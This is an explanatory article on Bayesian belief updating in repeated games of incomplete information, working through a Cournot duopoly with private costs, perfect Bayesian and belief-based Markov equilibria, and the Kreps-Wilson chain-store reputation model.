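# Beliefs as state variables: Bayesian learning about rivals' types in repeated competition

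## From a fixed prior to a belief that changes with each move

A repeated game of incomplete information is a model in which the same players meet over several rounds and at least one of them has a private characteristic that matters to the others. For instance, a manufacturer knows its own production cost, while its competitor can only guess at it. Economists use such models to study oligopoly, bargaining and auctions. Rivals cannot observe the private characteristic directly, but each move its owner makes gives them evidence about it, so their beliefs change over the rounds. Those beliefs affect how the rivals will play next, so they become part of the situation in which everyone chooses the next move. A player who understands this may choose a move partly to influence what rivals believe.

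### Types and the common prior

Before the late 1960s, game theory dealt almost entirely with players who know each other's payoffs. Dropping that assumption seemed to lead to an endless regress. *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* (Harsanyi, 1967) uses the example of two firms that set prices without knowing each other's costs. Firm 1's best price depends on what it expects firm 2's costs to be, on what it thinks firm 2 expects about firm 1's costs, on what it thinks firm 2 thinks about that, and so on without end. A model built this way needs a probability distribution at every level, each one over the possible distributions one level down.

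Harsanyi solved this problem by adding a lottery at the start of the game. Chance, which game theorists call Nature, draws each player's private characteristics (the player's type) from a probability distribution that everybody knows, and each player sees only their own draw. In the pricing example, Nature makes two draws for each firm, one for its costs and finances and one for how much it knows about the other firm. Anyone who knows the joint distribution of all four draws can work out what a firm with given draws believes, and what its rival believes about those beliefs. A single distribution therefore replaces the layers of expectations about expectations, and uncertainty about the game becomes uncertainty about a chance move, which existing theory could already handle.

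A player's prior is the set of probabilities it assigns to a rival's possible types before seeing any move. Harsanyi's main model gives all players the same underlying distribution, the common prior, which is a stronger assumption than it looks. Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, proves its best-known consequence, a theorem that Robert Aumann published in 1976. If two people share a prior, and their current probabilities for some event are common knowledge (both know them, know that the other knows them, and so on), then those probabilities must be equal, even if they are based on different information. Harsanyi also extended the theory to players whose probabilities do not come from a common prior, but the common prior is the natural place to begin, and the duopoly that follows assumes it.

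### One round of competition

Two firms sell the same good and choose their outputs at the same time. The price is 10 minus total output. Firm 1's cost is 2 per unit, which both firms know. Firm 2's cost is either 1 or 3 per unit. Firm 2 knows which, but firm 1 knows only that this cost is 1 with probability μ.

The solution concept for a one-shot game of this kind is Bayesian Nash equilibrium, which assigns an action to every type of every player so that each type's action is a best reply given the prior over the others' types. Here the equilibrium consists of three outputs: q₁ for firm 1, q_L for firm 2 if its cost is low, and q_H for firm 2 if its cost is high.

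With cost c, firm 2 earns (10 − q₁ − q₂ − c)q₂, which is largest at q₂ = (10 − c − q₁)/2. So q_L = (9 − q₁)/2 and q_H = (7 − q₁)/2. Firm 1 faces an unknown rival and replies to its average output:

q₁ = (8 − [μq_L + (1 − μ)q_H]) / 2

Substituting the first two expressions into this one gives q₁ = 3 − 2μ/3, and therefore q_L = 3 + μ/3 and q_H = 2 + μ/3. At μ = 1/2, firm 1 produces 8/3, and firm 2 produces 19/6 if it is type L or 13/6 if it is type H.

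In this equilibrium firm 2's profit margin equals its output, so its profit is its output squared:

| μ (probability of low cost) | Firm 1's output | Firm 2's profit, cost 1: (3 + μ/3)² | Firm 2's profit, cost 3: (2 + μ/3)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 9.00 | 4.00 |
| 1/4 | 2.83 | 9.51 | 4.34 |
| 1/2 | 2.67 | 10.03 | 4.69 |
| 3/4 | 2.50 | 10.56 | 5.06 |
| 1 | 2.33 | 11.11 | 5.44 |

Within each profit column, firm 2's cost is fixed and only firm 1's belief changes. The more confident firm 1 is that firm 2 has a low cost, the more output it expects from firm 2 and the less it produces itself, which leaves firm 2 with a higher price whatever its actual cost. Moving μ from 0 to 1 raises the low-cost firm's profit by 2.11 and the high-cost firm's by 1.44, but the high-cost firm gains more as a share of profit, about 36 per cent against 23.

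At μ = 1/2, a low-cost firm 2 would pay up to 1.08 to prove its cost, and a high-cost firm 2 would pay up to 0.69 to keep its cost hidden. In a single round, neither can influence firm 1's belief. Firm 1 picks its output before it sees firm 2's, and it would learn nothing from an announcement, because a firm with either cost would announce the low one.

Hurkens points out in *Bayesian Nash Equilibrium in ‘Linear’ Cournot Models with Private Information about Costs* that authors often ignore the requirement that prices and quantities cannot be negative in linear examples like this one. With the numbers above, the requirement is always met, since no output falls below 2 and no price below 4.

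The example is also special because firm 1 has no private information. In *Bayesian Games*, Dean (2017) solves a duopoly in which both firms have private costs and the rival's cost matches one's own with probability α. Unless α is 1/2, a firm's own cost is evidence about its rival's before anyone has moved. Each firm then has a private belief, based on information others lack, while an outsider who sees only what everyone sees has the public belief. In the running example, firm 1's belief and the public belief are both μ, which makes it a good example for following how a belief changes.

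### What a move does to the belief

Let the firms meet repeatedly, with firm 2's cost fixed for good at the start. To keep the arithmetic small, suppose that all firm 1 learns from a round is whether firm 2 ran a promotion, and that a low-cost firm 2 runs one with probability 3/4 and a high-cost firm 2 with probability 1/4. Write σ_L(a) and σ_H(a) for the probabilities with which the two types make the move a. Bayes' rule turns the old belief μ into a new one, the posterior μ′:

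μ′ = μσ_L(a) / [μσ_L(a) + (1 − μ)σ_H(a)]

The update is easier to do mentally using odds. The new odds on the low cost are the old odds times the likelihood ratio σ_L(a)/σ_H(a). If the belief starts at μ = 1/2, or odds of 1 to 1, a promotion multiplies the odds by 3 and raises the belief to 3/4. A second promotion raises it to 9/10. If the rival doesn't promote in the second round, the odds fall by a factor of 3 and the belief returns to 1/2.

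The prior still affects the belief after each update. Liang gives the standard medical example of a condition that affects 1 per cent of people and a test that is positive for 95 per cent of those who have it and 5 per cent of those who do not. The likelihood ratio is 19, but a person who tests positive has only about a 16 per cent chance of having the condition. Similarly, a firm that thinks low-cost rivals are very rare should still doubt that its rival is low-cost after one aggressive move.

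The calculation is the same for a longer history. *The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (2025) gives the general formula. The belief in a type equals its prior times the probability, given that type, of every move the informed player has made so far, divided by the sum of these products over all types. The uninformed player's strategy does not enter the formula, and the informed player's true type matters only through the moves it leads to. As teaching notes from Ohio State put it, "You can't signal what you don't know," so Firm 1's own moves are not evidence about its rival's type. If Firm 1 has several rivals whose types are independent, one rival's moves do not change its beliefs about another.

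### Why the belief has no predictable drift

Suppose firm 1 has seen one promotion and holds the belief μ = 3/4. It expects another with probability 3/4 × 3/4 + 1/4 × 1/4 = 5/8. If it sees one, its belief will rise to 9/10. If it doesn't, which happens with probability 3/8, its belief will fall to 1/2. Its expected belief is therefore 5/8 × 9/10 + 3/8 × 1/2 = 3/4, the same as its current belief.

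The expected posterior always equals the prior. The probability of seeing move a is the denominator in Bayes' rule, so that probability times μ′ equals μσ_L(a). Summing over all possible moves gives μ, because the σ_L(a) sum to 1. The belief is therefore a martingale, a process whose expected next value is its present value. Liang's intuition is that someone who expects to change their mind in a known direction should have done so already. Nothing else restricts the belief, since some pattern of behaviour by the two types would produce any set of posteriors that averages back to the prior.

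The result holds for an observer who sees only public moves and knows how likely each type is to make each move. Firm 2 also knows its own cost, so its expectation differs. At μ = 1/2, a low-cost firm 2 expects firm 1's belief to be 5/8 after the next round, and a high-cost firm 2 expects 3/8. *Posterior Probabilities* (Hart and Rinott, 2022) shows that, in general, when the data come from the true type, the probability attached to that type rises on average with each observation, whatever has happened before. With two types, the probability of the false one must therefore fall on average. With three or more, the expected probability of a false type can rise and fall many times before it approaches zero, and Hart and Rinott construct examples of this, some as simple as repeated coin tosses. A firm with a medium cost could therefore expect its rival to become, for a while, more convinced that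 the firm's cost is low.

Knowing the strategies matters just as much. Suppose a high-cost firm 2 starts promoting with probability 3/4, as a low-cost firm would, without firm 1 knowing. Firm 1 keeps using the old formula, so its belief rises on average from 1/2 to 5/8, instead of falling to 3/8 as it would if firm 2 had kept to the high-cost strategy. This difference is the gain from signalling, which means choosing an action partly because it changes what rivals believe about one's type. The gain lasts only until firm 1 realises that both types promote equally often. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and a promotion no longer changes the belief. So in equilibrium players may try hard to influence the belief, but it still has no drift from the viewpoint of an outsider who understands the game.

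### Equilibrium when beliefs can move

Bayesian Nash equilibrium is too weak for a game with several rounds because it tests plans only from the start of the game. It would allow a firm to threaten ruinous behaviour in a situation that never comes up. In games without private information, the usual solution is subgame perfection, which requires the plans to form an equilibrium in every self-contained part of the game. Subgame perfection has no effect here. According to lecture notes from MIT, when payoffs depend on Nature's opening draw, the only self-contained part is the entire game, even if everybody sees every move. One can analyse the second round as a separate game only after specifying what the players believe when it begins.

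Perfect Bayesian equilibrium supplies those beliefs. It is a set of strategies and beliefs in which the strategies are optimal at every point given the beliefs, and the beliefs follow from the strategies by Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies. Strategies and beliefs must be found together, because firm 2's best move depends on how firm 1 will interpret it, and the right interpretation depends on what each type of firm 2 does. Play is separating if different types act differently, so that one move reveals the type, and pooling if they act alike, so that observers learn nothing. In mixed play, the types randomise and their moves partly overlap, as in the promotion example.

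Bayes' rule does not apply after a move that no type ever makes in equilibrium, because the move has probability zero and the rule would divide by zero. The modeller has to choose what rivals would believe after such a move, which is called an off-path belief. *Dynamic Games with Incomplete Information* (Rasmusen, 2005) has an example where this choice decides the outcome. An entrant is strong or weak with equal probability and knows which. If it enters, the incumbent can accommodate it and earn 50, or fight and earn 60 against a weak entrant and 0 against a strong one.

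In one equilibrium, both types enter. The incumbent learns nothing from entry, expects 30 from fighting, and accommodates. In another, both types stay out because the incumbent would fight. The second equilibrium requires the incumbent to believe, after an unexpected entry, that the entrant is strong with probability below 1/6. If that probability is 0.1, for example, fighting is worth 54. No move that occurs in this equilibrium can contradict the belief, but a probability of 0.1 implies that weak entrants enter by mistake nine times as often as strong ones, and it is hard to see why they would. If the incumbent simply kept its prior after the unexpected entry, a rule Rasmusen calls passive conjectures, the second equilibrium would no longer hold. No equilibrium in this game separates the types, because if only strong entrants came in, the incumbent would accommodate every entrant, and weak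 ones would then enter too.

Economists have proposed many ways to restrict off-path beliefs. One of the best known, the intuitive criterion of In-Koo Cho and David Kreps, gives zero probability to any type that could not gain from the surprising move, however rivals interpreted it. It rules out neither type in the entry example, because both would gain if the incumbent accommodated them. Economists are still working on the question. Watson (2025) proposes a condition called plain consistency, which requires players to update separately about separate parts of a rival's strategy. It covers infinite games, such as the duopoly, where a firm can choose any output from a continuum. Sequential equilibrium, a stricter relative of perfect Bayesian equilibrium, is not defined for these games.

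A state variable is a summary of the past that is enough for choosing the next move and forecasting what follows, and a Markov strategy depends on the past only through state variables. In *Markov Perfect Equilibrium*, Maskin and Tirole (2001) make this precise for games where everyone sees all actions by letting players treat two histories differently only if the histories differ in something that affects payoffs from then on. They also answer an objection by Ariel Rubinstein. Suppose a bargainer's fixed strategy is to demand half the surplus, but he has demanded 60 per cent seventeen times in a row. If strategies ignore the past, the other side must still expect a demand for half, which is absurd. Maskin and Tirole reply that Rubinstein is really describing players who are unsure of each other's preferences, and that the right concept for them is Markov perfect Bayesian equilibrium, a perfect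 Bayesian equilibrium in which history matters only through beliefs and other state variables. In that equilibrium the seventeen demands matter because they change the other side's belief.

### Three treatments of the same rival

Go back to the duopoly at μ = 1/2, let firm 1 see firm 2's exact output after each round, and suppose that it always faces the same firm 2. Economists have modelled such a rival in three ways. The differences show up in the value function, a player's expected total future payoff written as a function of the state. For firm 2 with cost c it satisfies

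V_c(μ) = max over q of { π_c(q, μ) + δE[V_c(μ′)] }

where π_c(q, μ) is this round's profit from output q when firm 1 acts on belief μ, and δ, between 0 and 1, is the discount factor, the weight on next round's payoffs relative to this round's.

With a **fixed prior**, μ′ always equals μ, so firm 1 produces 8/3 every round and firm 2 produces 19/6 or 13/6, depending on its cost. If firm 2's cost never changes, firm 1 ignores the evidence in firm 2's past outputs, but it loses little. Against a steady 19/6 its best output would be 29/12, and producing 8/3 instead loses it 1/16 a round, about 1 per cent of its profit. If Nature redraws the cost independently every round, firm 1 makes no mistake, because past outputs carry no information about the next cost. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (Aguirregabiria, Collard-Wexler and Ryan, 2021) reports that most empirical work on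 dynamic competition assumes private information of this short-lived kind.

**Updating by players who care only about the current round.** Firm 1 now learns, but firm 2 acts as if δ were zero, so they play the first round as the one-shot game. Firm 1 then sees firm 2 produce 19/6 or 13/6, and its belief that firm 2 has low costs jumps to 1 or 0. From the second round on, firm 1 produces 7/3 against a low-cost rival, whose profit rises from 10.03 to 11.11. Against a high-cost rival it produces 3, and the rival's profit falls from 4.69 to 4. This may be a fair description of managers who will soon leave their jobs, but it poorly describes a firm that expects to be in the market for years.

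**Updating by players who foresee how their moves change beliefs.** A patient firm 2 with the high cost will notice that producing 13/6 reveals its cost. Because q now affects μ′ as well as this round's profit, it has a reason to produce more than it otherwise would, and a low-cost firm has a reason to produce more still to avoid being mistaken for it. How much more each type produces depends on δ, and working that out takes at least a two-period version of the duopoly. Reputation works the same way, as when an incumbent fights early entrants to deter later ones. Firm 1 knows that firm 2 has these motives and interprets each output accordingly, so its earlier inferences from 19/6 and 13/6 no longer hold. Only this third treatment requires perfect Bayesian equilibrium in full, since firm 2 has to work out what firm 1 would conclude from outputs that firm 2 never means to choose.

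It is also much harder to solve. Aguirregabiria and colleagues point out that when private information lasts, the full history of states and decisions becomes relevant to payoffs, because any past move by a rival, considered with its circumstances, may help reveal that rival's type. In the duopoly, the single number μ can summarize that history, largely because firm 1 has no private information of its own.

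## Choosing the state: when a belief can replace the whole history

A modeller of repeated competition has to decide what players may base their moves on. Letting them use the whole history rules out no strategies but soon becomes unworkable. If two firms each choose between two moves in every round, there are 4 possible public histories after one round and more than a million after ten, and a strategy must specify each type's move after every one of them. The belief μ in the duopoly is a single number between 0 and 1 however long the firms have competed. Using it in place of the history makes the analysis much simpler, but only some games allow this.

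### When a player's own type and the public belief are enough

Vasal, Sinha and Anastasopoulos (2015), in *A systematic process for evaluating structured perfect Bayesian equilibria in dynamic games*, study a model in which a belief can replace the whole history. Everyone sees all past moves, each player knows its own type exactly, and the types are independent. A type may change over time, as when a firm's cost falls with experience, as long as the types remain independent of each other given the moves.

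In such a game, a firm has a private record of its own past and present costs and a public record of everyone's moves. It needs only its present cost from the private record. Its past costs no longer affect its profit and give no information about its rivals' costs, and its rivals cannot react to costs they never saw.

A firm can use the public record as evidence about its rivals' costs and, if their strategies refer to the record, to predict their moves. If the rivals base their moves only on their own costs and the public belief, the record matters only as evidence, which the belief already contains. The firm can therefore do no better than to play the same way. Ouyang, Tavafoghi and Teneketzis (2015), in *Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information*, prove this for a similar model. The result doesn't assume that firms forget the history, since each firm's strategy must do at least as well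 as every alternative, including those that use the full history.

Independence also reduces the belief to one probability for each firm. With five firms and two possible costs for each, the state has 5 numbers, whereas a general distribution over the 32 combinations of costs would need 31.

Vasal and colleagues also prove that players can get the payoffs from any set of strategies by using strategies based only on current types and the public belief. This result does not extend to equilibria, because the belief-based version of one player's strategy depends on the strategies of all the others. A change in one player's original strategy therefore need not correspond to a change in only that player's belief-based strategy, and a set of strategies that was an equilibrium can stop being one when converted to belief-based form.

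### The update depends on the strategy attributed to the rival

To apply Bayes' rule, observers need the probabilities σ_L(a) and σ_H(a) with which the two types make move a. They never see these probabilities, so they must use the ones they attribute to the rival.

Suppose firm 1 believes with probability μ = 1/2 that firm 2 is low-cost, and firm 2 runs a promotion. If firm 1 thinks that a low-cost firm promotes with probability 0.8 and a high-cost firm with probability 0.4, its belief rises to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.2) = 2/3. If it thinks that both types promote with probability 0.8, its belief stays at 1/2. Firm 1's updated belief therefore depends on how likely it thinks each type is to promote, as well as on the promotion itself.

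If types can change between rounds, the update must also account for possible changes. Suppose a firm keeps its current cost with probability 0.9 and switches to the other one with probability 0.1. The belief of 2/3 about this round's cost then becomes a belief of 2/3 × 0.9 + 1/3 × 0.1 ≈ 0.63 about next round's cost.

A single person filtering noisy data needs no such theory. A firm without rivals might want to know whether demand is strong, and know that sales beat their target with probability 0.8 if it is and 0.4 if it isn't. One month of beating the target raises its belief that demand is strong from 1/2 to 2/3, whatever it was planning to do. If its own price affects sales, it must also account for the price it charged, but not for its strategy for choosing prices. Tang, Subramanian and Teneketzis (2024) stress this difference in *Information Compression in Dynamic Games*. A single decision-maker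 can always replace the data with a belief about the hidden state without losing anything, and can work out that belief before choosing a strategy.

Some games keep this convenience. Ouyang and colleagues sort games by who still cares about a player's private information after the current round. If nobody does, as when each firm draws a new cost every round, the relevant beliefs do not depend on strategies. If the information still matters to its owner, as in the duopoly, rivals will use their beliefs about it to predict the owner's moves. If it matters only to the others, as when an adviser with no stake in the facts reports to someone who must act on them, the adviser may or may not reveal anything.

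When moves reveal something about a rival's type, working backwards from the last round becomes circular. The belief in round 5 depends on how players were expected to behave in rounds 1 to 4, which the calculation has not reached yet.

### Solving backwards, one belief at a time

Vasal and colleagues get around this by solving each round for every belief that players might hold when it begins, without asking how they came to hold it:

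1. Set the value of the game after the last round to zero.
2. In the last round, take each possible public belief in turn. For each one, find a map from types to actions that is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, and record what each type earns.
3. In the round before, take each belief again and look for a map σ̃ that is optimal when everybody updates by assuming σ̃. Each type counts its profit in this round plus the recorded value at the belief that its move will lead to.
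4. Record each type's total expected payoff at that belief, move back one round, and repeat until the first.
5. Now go forwards. Start at the prior, look up the map for that belief, let the players move, update with the same map, and look up the map for the new belief.

For a player of type c whose type does not change, step 3 can be written

σ̃_c ∈ argmax over s of E_s{ π_c(a, μ) + δV_c(μ′(a, σ̃)) }

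where s is a way of choosing among actions, a is the resulting set of moves, and μ′(a, σ̃) is the belief after a when observers attribute σ̃ to everyone. The map σ̃ appears on both sides. The player may vary s but not the σ̃ inside the update, because rivals see only its move and go on interpreting it by the equilibrium map. Finding σ̃ is therefore a fixed-point problem, and a harder one than an ordinary best reply.

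Their example is a contribution game with two rounds and no discounting. In each round, two firms decide separately whether to pay for something that benefits both, such as advertising for a product they both sell. Each firm gets 1 if at least one pays. Paying costs a low-cost firm 0.2 and a high-cost firm 1.2, and each firm has a low cost with probability 0.9. The symbols μ₁ and μ₂ denote the public beliefs that firm 1 and firm 2 have low costs.

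In the last round a high-cost firm never pays. A low-cost firm gets 0.8 by paying, so it prefers to hold back only if it thinks the other will pay with probability above 0.8. One solution for every pair of beliefs is:

| Beliefs before the last round | Low-cost firm 1 | Low-cost firm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| μ₁ and μ₂ both above 0.8 | pays with probability 0.8/μ₁ | pays with probability 0.8/μ₂ |
| μ₁ above 0.8, μ₂ below | pays | holds back |
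| μ₁ below 0.8, μ₂ above | holds back | pays |
| both below 0.8 | pays | pays |

Both beliefs are 0.9 in the first round. At one fixed point for these beliefs, firm 1 never pays and firm 2 pays exactly when its cost is low. Given this map, firm 2's choice reveals whether its cost is low.

If a low-cost firm 2 pays, it gets 0.8 now. The beliefs become 0.9 and 1, so both firms randomise in the last round and firm 2 expects another 0.8, for a total of 1.6. If it holds back, it gets nothing now, but firm 1 concludes that firm 2 has a high cost. A low-cost firm 1 will then pay for certain, which is worth 0.9 to firm 2, so a low-cost firm 2 does better by paying. A high-cost firm 2 would get −0.2 + 0.8 = 0.6 from paying and 0.9 from holding back, so it holds back. A low-cost firm 1 gets 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7 by leaving the first payment to firm 2, against 1.6 from paying.

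Suppose the calculation had wrongly updated firm 1's belief using firm 2's deviation, as though firm 1 knew that a low-cost firm 2 was now holding back too. Firm 1 would then learn nothing from the refusal, μ₂ would stay at 0.9, and the last round would be worth only 0.8 to firm 2. The extra 0.1 in the correct calculation comes from misleading firm 1, and a method that left it out would miss the incentive to signal.

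The example has several equilibria. Swapping the firms' roles gives a second one, and there is also a symmetric equilibrium in which each low-cost firm pays in the first round with probability of about 0.74. Off-path beliefs matter here, as they did in Rasmusen's entry example. In the first equilibrium, neither type of firm 1 pays in the first round, and Vasal and colleagues assume that an unexpected payment would leave the belief about firm 1 unchanged.

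Ouyang and colleagues reach nearly the same procedure by splitting what players know into common information, which everybody has, and private information. They form the public belief from the common information alone. Each round then becomes a one-shot Bayesian game, with the public belief as the prior and the recorded values added to the payoffs. Their state also includes a second belief, which an observer would hold after seeing the moves without considering why players made them. Because of this second belief, players who see a surprising move can suspect a rival of almost any motive, but they cannot believe in a state of the world that no strategy could have produced.

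If the game has no last round, the backward calculation has no starting point. Vasal and colleagues replace it with a single equation that must be solved for the map and the value function together. For a single decision-maker, repeated substitution is sure to converge on the value function, but that argument relies on each step being a maximisation, and here each step is a fixed-point problem. They prove that any bounded solution of the equation gives a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, but this does not establish that a solution exists.

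### Beliefs at which no solution exists

The best-known warning against relying on beliefs to replace the history comes from Kreps and Wilson (1982), *Reputation and Imperfect Information*. The paper studies an incumbent facing a series of possible entrants, who suspect that it may enjoy fighting them. Kreps and Wilson find an equilibrium in which the entrants' belief is enough to summarise past play, but they call themselves "lucky" to have found it and add that such equilibria do not exist in general.

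Changing one of their payoffs shows why. Fighting lowers an ordinary incumbent's payoff by 1, and each entrant that stays out raises it by b. Late in the game this incumbent randomises between fighting and giving in, so both must give it the same expected payoff. If b is 2, the next entrant can make them equal by staying out half the time. If b is 0.4, even an entrant that is certain to stay out does not make up for the loss from fighting, so the reward has to be spread over several rounds. The entrants then need to know both the belief and what happened in the last j rounds, where j is the smallest number for which j times b exceeds 1, which is 3 in this case.

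The same difficulty can leave step 3 of the backward method without a solution. Suppose a possible entrant initially believes that firm 2 has a low cost with probability 1/2. A low-cost firm 2 always promotes, because promotions are profitable for it whatever its rival concludes. A high-cost firm 2 loses 1/2 if it promotes. After seeing whether firm 2 promoted, the entrant stays out if it believes the probability of a low cost is above 2/3 and enters if it believes the probability is below 2/3. Keeping the entrant out is worth 1 to firm 2.

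If the high-cost type promotes with probability r, a promotion raises the belief to 1/(1 + r). When r is below 1/2, the belief exceeds 2/3, the entrant stays out, and the high-cost type would want to promote every time. When r is above 1/2, the belief stays below 2/3, the entrant enters, and the high-cost type would never want to promote. That leaves r = 1/2, where the belief is 2/3 and the entrant is indifferent. If the modeller has already specified that an indifferent entrant stays out, the high-cost type would still want to promote every time, so there is no solution.

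The modeller can let the indifferent entrant stay out with probability 1/2, which makes the high-cost type indifferent too. But suppose the loss from a promotion is sometimes 1/2 and sometimes 1/4, depending on market conditions that everyone sees at the time. To keep the high-cost type indifferent, the entrant must stay out with probability 1/2 after a loss of 1/2 and with probability 1/4 after a loss of 1/4. The belief is 2/3 in both cases, and last round's market conditions no longer affect anybody's profit. So no equilibrium of this game depends on the belief alone, but there is one in which the entrant also remembers how much the promotion lost.

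The usual proofs that an equilibrium exists need payoffs to vary smoothly with strategies, so they do not apply when the value function jumps, as it often does. Ouyang and colleagues solve an example in which two devices share a radio channel and a message is lost if both transmit at once. Suppose that one device has a message to send and the other has one with probability 1/2. In the last round, the first device expects a payoff of 0 if the other believes the first has a message with probability just under 2/3, and a payoff of 1 if that probability is 2/3, because the other then gives way.

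Ouyang and colleagues nevertheless conjectured that belief-based equilibria always exist in their model. *Dynamic Games among Teams with Delayed Intra-Team Information Sharing* (Tang, Tavafoghi and colleagues, 2021) gives a counterexample. It shows that an equilibrium between competing teams always exists if players condense only their private information, but may not if they also condense the public record into a belief. Maskin and Tirole had found the same kind of failure in games where each player has a fixed private type. They proposed using the limit of approximate equilibria, in which players may fall short of their best reply by smaller and smaller amounts.

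A perfect Bayesian equilibrium always exists in a finite game, but there may be none that can be written in terms of beliefs. The known guarantees that such an equilibrium exists are narrow. Ouyang and colleagues prove existence when private information does not affect its owner's payoff and moves do not affect how types change, but in the equilibrium they construct nobody's move depends on private information, so players learn nothing about it from each other's moves. Vasal and colleagues give a condition on the points where payoffs jump. The first round of their contribution game violates it and still has a solution, so in practice a modeller has to look for a solution and check. In 2024, Tang and colleagues regarded it as an open problem whether any summary that depends on strategies, as the public belief does, can guarantee an equilibrium.

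### Dependent types and unseen actions

The reduction also requires everyone to hold the same belief about a given firm. When costs are correlated, each firm instead has a private belief about its rival, as in Dean's duopoly. Firm 2 then has to form a belief about firm 1's belief to predict firm 1's move. That belief is private too, so the regress of beliefs about beliefs that Harsanyi removed from the start of the game returns in every round.

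*Structured Equilibria for Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information and Dependent Types* (2025) shows that in one important case the chain stops at the second step. Players want to know a fixed feature of the world, such as the quality of a new product. Each receives private noisy signals about it in every round, and everyone sees all the moves. The signals are dependent because they all reflect the same quality, but they are independent given that quality.

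Suppose the public record implies that firm 2 is optimistic with probability 0.8 if the product is good and 0.3 if it is bad. If firm 1 puts probability 0.7 on a good product, it will think firm 2 is optimistic with probability 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.65. If it puts 0.4 on a good product, the answer is 0.5. Anyone who knows firm 1's belief about the product can do this calculation, so firm 1's belief about firm 2's belief contains no further private information. The state therefore needs only a player's own belief and a public belief. The paper works the method out fully for normally distributed signals, where the beliefs reduce to means and variances. The result does not cover signals that are related for some other reason, such as two firms buying the same market research.

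Unseen actions also create private beliefs. Suppose two firms set prices in secret and both see total industry sales. If firm 1 has cut its price and sales are normal, it knows that demand was weak. Firm 2 assumes that firm 1 charged the usual price, so it thinks demand was normal, and firm 1 knows that firm 2 is mistaken.

Tavafoghi, Ouyang and Teneketzis (2018), in *A Unified Approach to Dynamic Decision Problems with Asymmetric Information Part II*, extend the backward method to games like this. Each player condenses its private information into a smaller summary, and the public beliefs are about these summaries. The results require that whenever one player can tell that somebody has departed from the equilibrium, everyone can tell at the same moment from public information. Otherwise some players would still interpret the game by the equilibrium strategies while others knew that somebody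 had departed from them. Ouyang, Tavafoghi and Teneketzis (2023), in *An Approach to Stochastic Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information and Hidden Actions*, look for Bayesian Nash equilibria, a weaker kind of equilibrium, in games with hidden actions. Their procedure also works backwards and succeeds only if every step has a solution.

### What the Markov restriction excludes

Even where belief-based equilibria exist, they leave out some behaviour that economists care about, most clearly collusion. In the duopoly with a price of 10 minus total output, suppose both firms have a unit cost of 2 that everybody knows. In the one-shot equilibrium, each produces 8/3 and earns 7.11. If each produced 2 instead, each would earn 8, but a firm that cheated by producing 3 would earn 9 for one round.

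Suppose the firms compete forever, and each plans to produce 2 until somebody cheats and 8/3 from then on. Cheating gains 1 now and loses 0.89 in every later round, so the plan is an equilibrium if δ is at least 9/17, or about 0.53. The firms cannot follow this plan if their strategies depend only on beliefs. Costs are known, so beliefs never change, and each firm must produce the same output whether or not anyone has cheated. The only equilibrium in belief-based strategies is for each firm to produce 8/3 in every round.

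When costs are private, a firm that expands its output can still provoke a reaction from its rival, but only by changing what the rival believes about the firm's cost. The restriction rules out both further reactions meant as punishment and the use of an irrelevant past event as a signal to switch equilibria.

Tavafoghi and colleagues defend the restriction by arguing that players in a complicated, changing environment already face a hard problem and are unlikely to coordinate on elaborate schemes of reward and punishment as well. Vasal and colleagues give economists' usual defence of Markov strategies, that simpler strategies are easier to settle on. These arguments are persuasive for a market with many firms and shifting costs, but much weaker for two firms in a stable market, where the threat in the example takes one sentence to state. An economist who imposed the restriction on data from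 such a pair would have to attribute their high prices to something other than the threat, and would most likely overestimate their costs.

Tang and colleagues (2024) offer a more cautious way to shrink the state. They define a summary, called unilaterally sufficient information, that a player can rely on whatever strategies the others use. If every player uses such summaries, all the payoffs from Bayesian Nash and sequential equilibria remain possible, although some payoffs from weaker forms of perfect Bayesian equilibrium can be lost. In a duopoly with changing costs, a firm can forget its own past costs but not its rival's past moves, so the firms can still punish each other. However, the state still grows with every round.

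## One uncertain side: solving an entry-deterrence game backwards over beliefs

The best-known model with a belief as its state variable is Kreps and Wilson's, in which an incumbent faces a series of possible entrants. Only the incumbent has private information, everyone sees every move, and the number of entrants is finite, so one can solve the game by hand, starting from the last entrant. Kreps and Wilson built the model to explain behaviour that a simpler game without private information could not explain.

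### The chain-store game

Selten (1974) set out the simpler game in *The Chain Store Paradox*. A chain store operates in N markets, and a different firm may enter each one. The firms decide in turn, and each sees what happened to those before it. If a firm stays out, it gets 0 and the chain store earns a, which is more than 1. If it enters, the chain store can either acquiesce, which gives the firm b (between 0 and 1) and the chain store 0, or fight, which gives the firm b − 1 and the chain store −1.

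Whether there are twenty markets or a thousand, the only subgame perfect equilibrium has every entrant coming in and the chain store never fighting. In the last market, the chain store has no later entrant to scare off, so it will acquiesce, and the last entrant comes in. The chain store's response to the second-last entrant therefore cannot affect the last market. Fighting would lower its payoff by 1 with no later gain, so the second-last entrant comes in too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier market. This result conflicts with common sense, which suggests that the chain store should fight the first few entrants to scare off the rest.

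Milgrom and Roberts (1982) point out in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* that the prediction holds even after the chain store has fought every entrant so far, so the next one still expects it to acquiesce. They also cite British and American government studies from the early twentieth century that found shipping lines using "fighting ships" to undercut new competitors, though it is hard to tell whether the lines meant to deter later entrants.

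Selten accepted the logic and concluded that explaining how people behave needs a theory of limited rationality. Rosenthal (1981), in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, proposed that each player should attach subjective probabilities to all later moves and then solve an ordinary decision problem. An entrant who had seen several fights could then expect another, but the analyst has to supply the probabilities from outside the game. Kreps and Wilson, and Milgrom and Roberts, kept the equilibrium analysis and changed what the entrants know. Selten's argument requires common knowledge that the chain store prefers to acquiesce. According to Kreps and Wilson, who credit Paul Milgrom with the point, the argument can fail even if every entrant knows this preference but is unsure whether the others do.

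### An incumbent that may like to fight

In Kreps and Wilson's version, the incumbent has one of two types. An ordinary incumbent has Selten's payoffs, and a tough one does better by fighting an entrant than by giving in to it:

| Outcome in one market | Entrant | Ordinary incumbent | Tough incumbent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entrant stays out | 0 | a | a |
| Entrant comes in, incumbent acquiesces | b | 0 | −1 |
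| Entrant comes in, incumbent fights | b − 1 | −1 | 0 |

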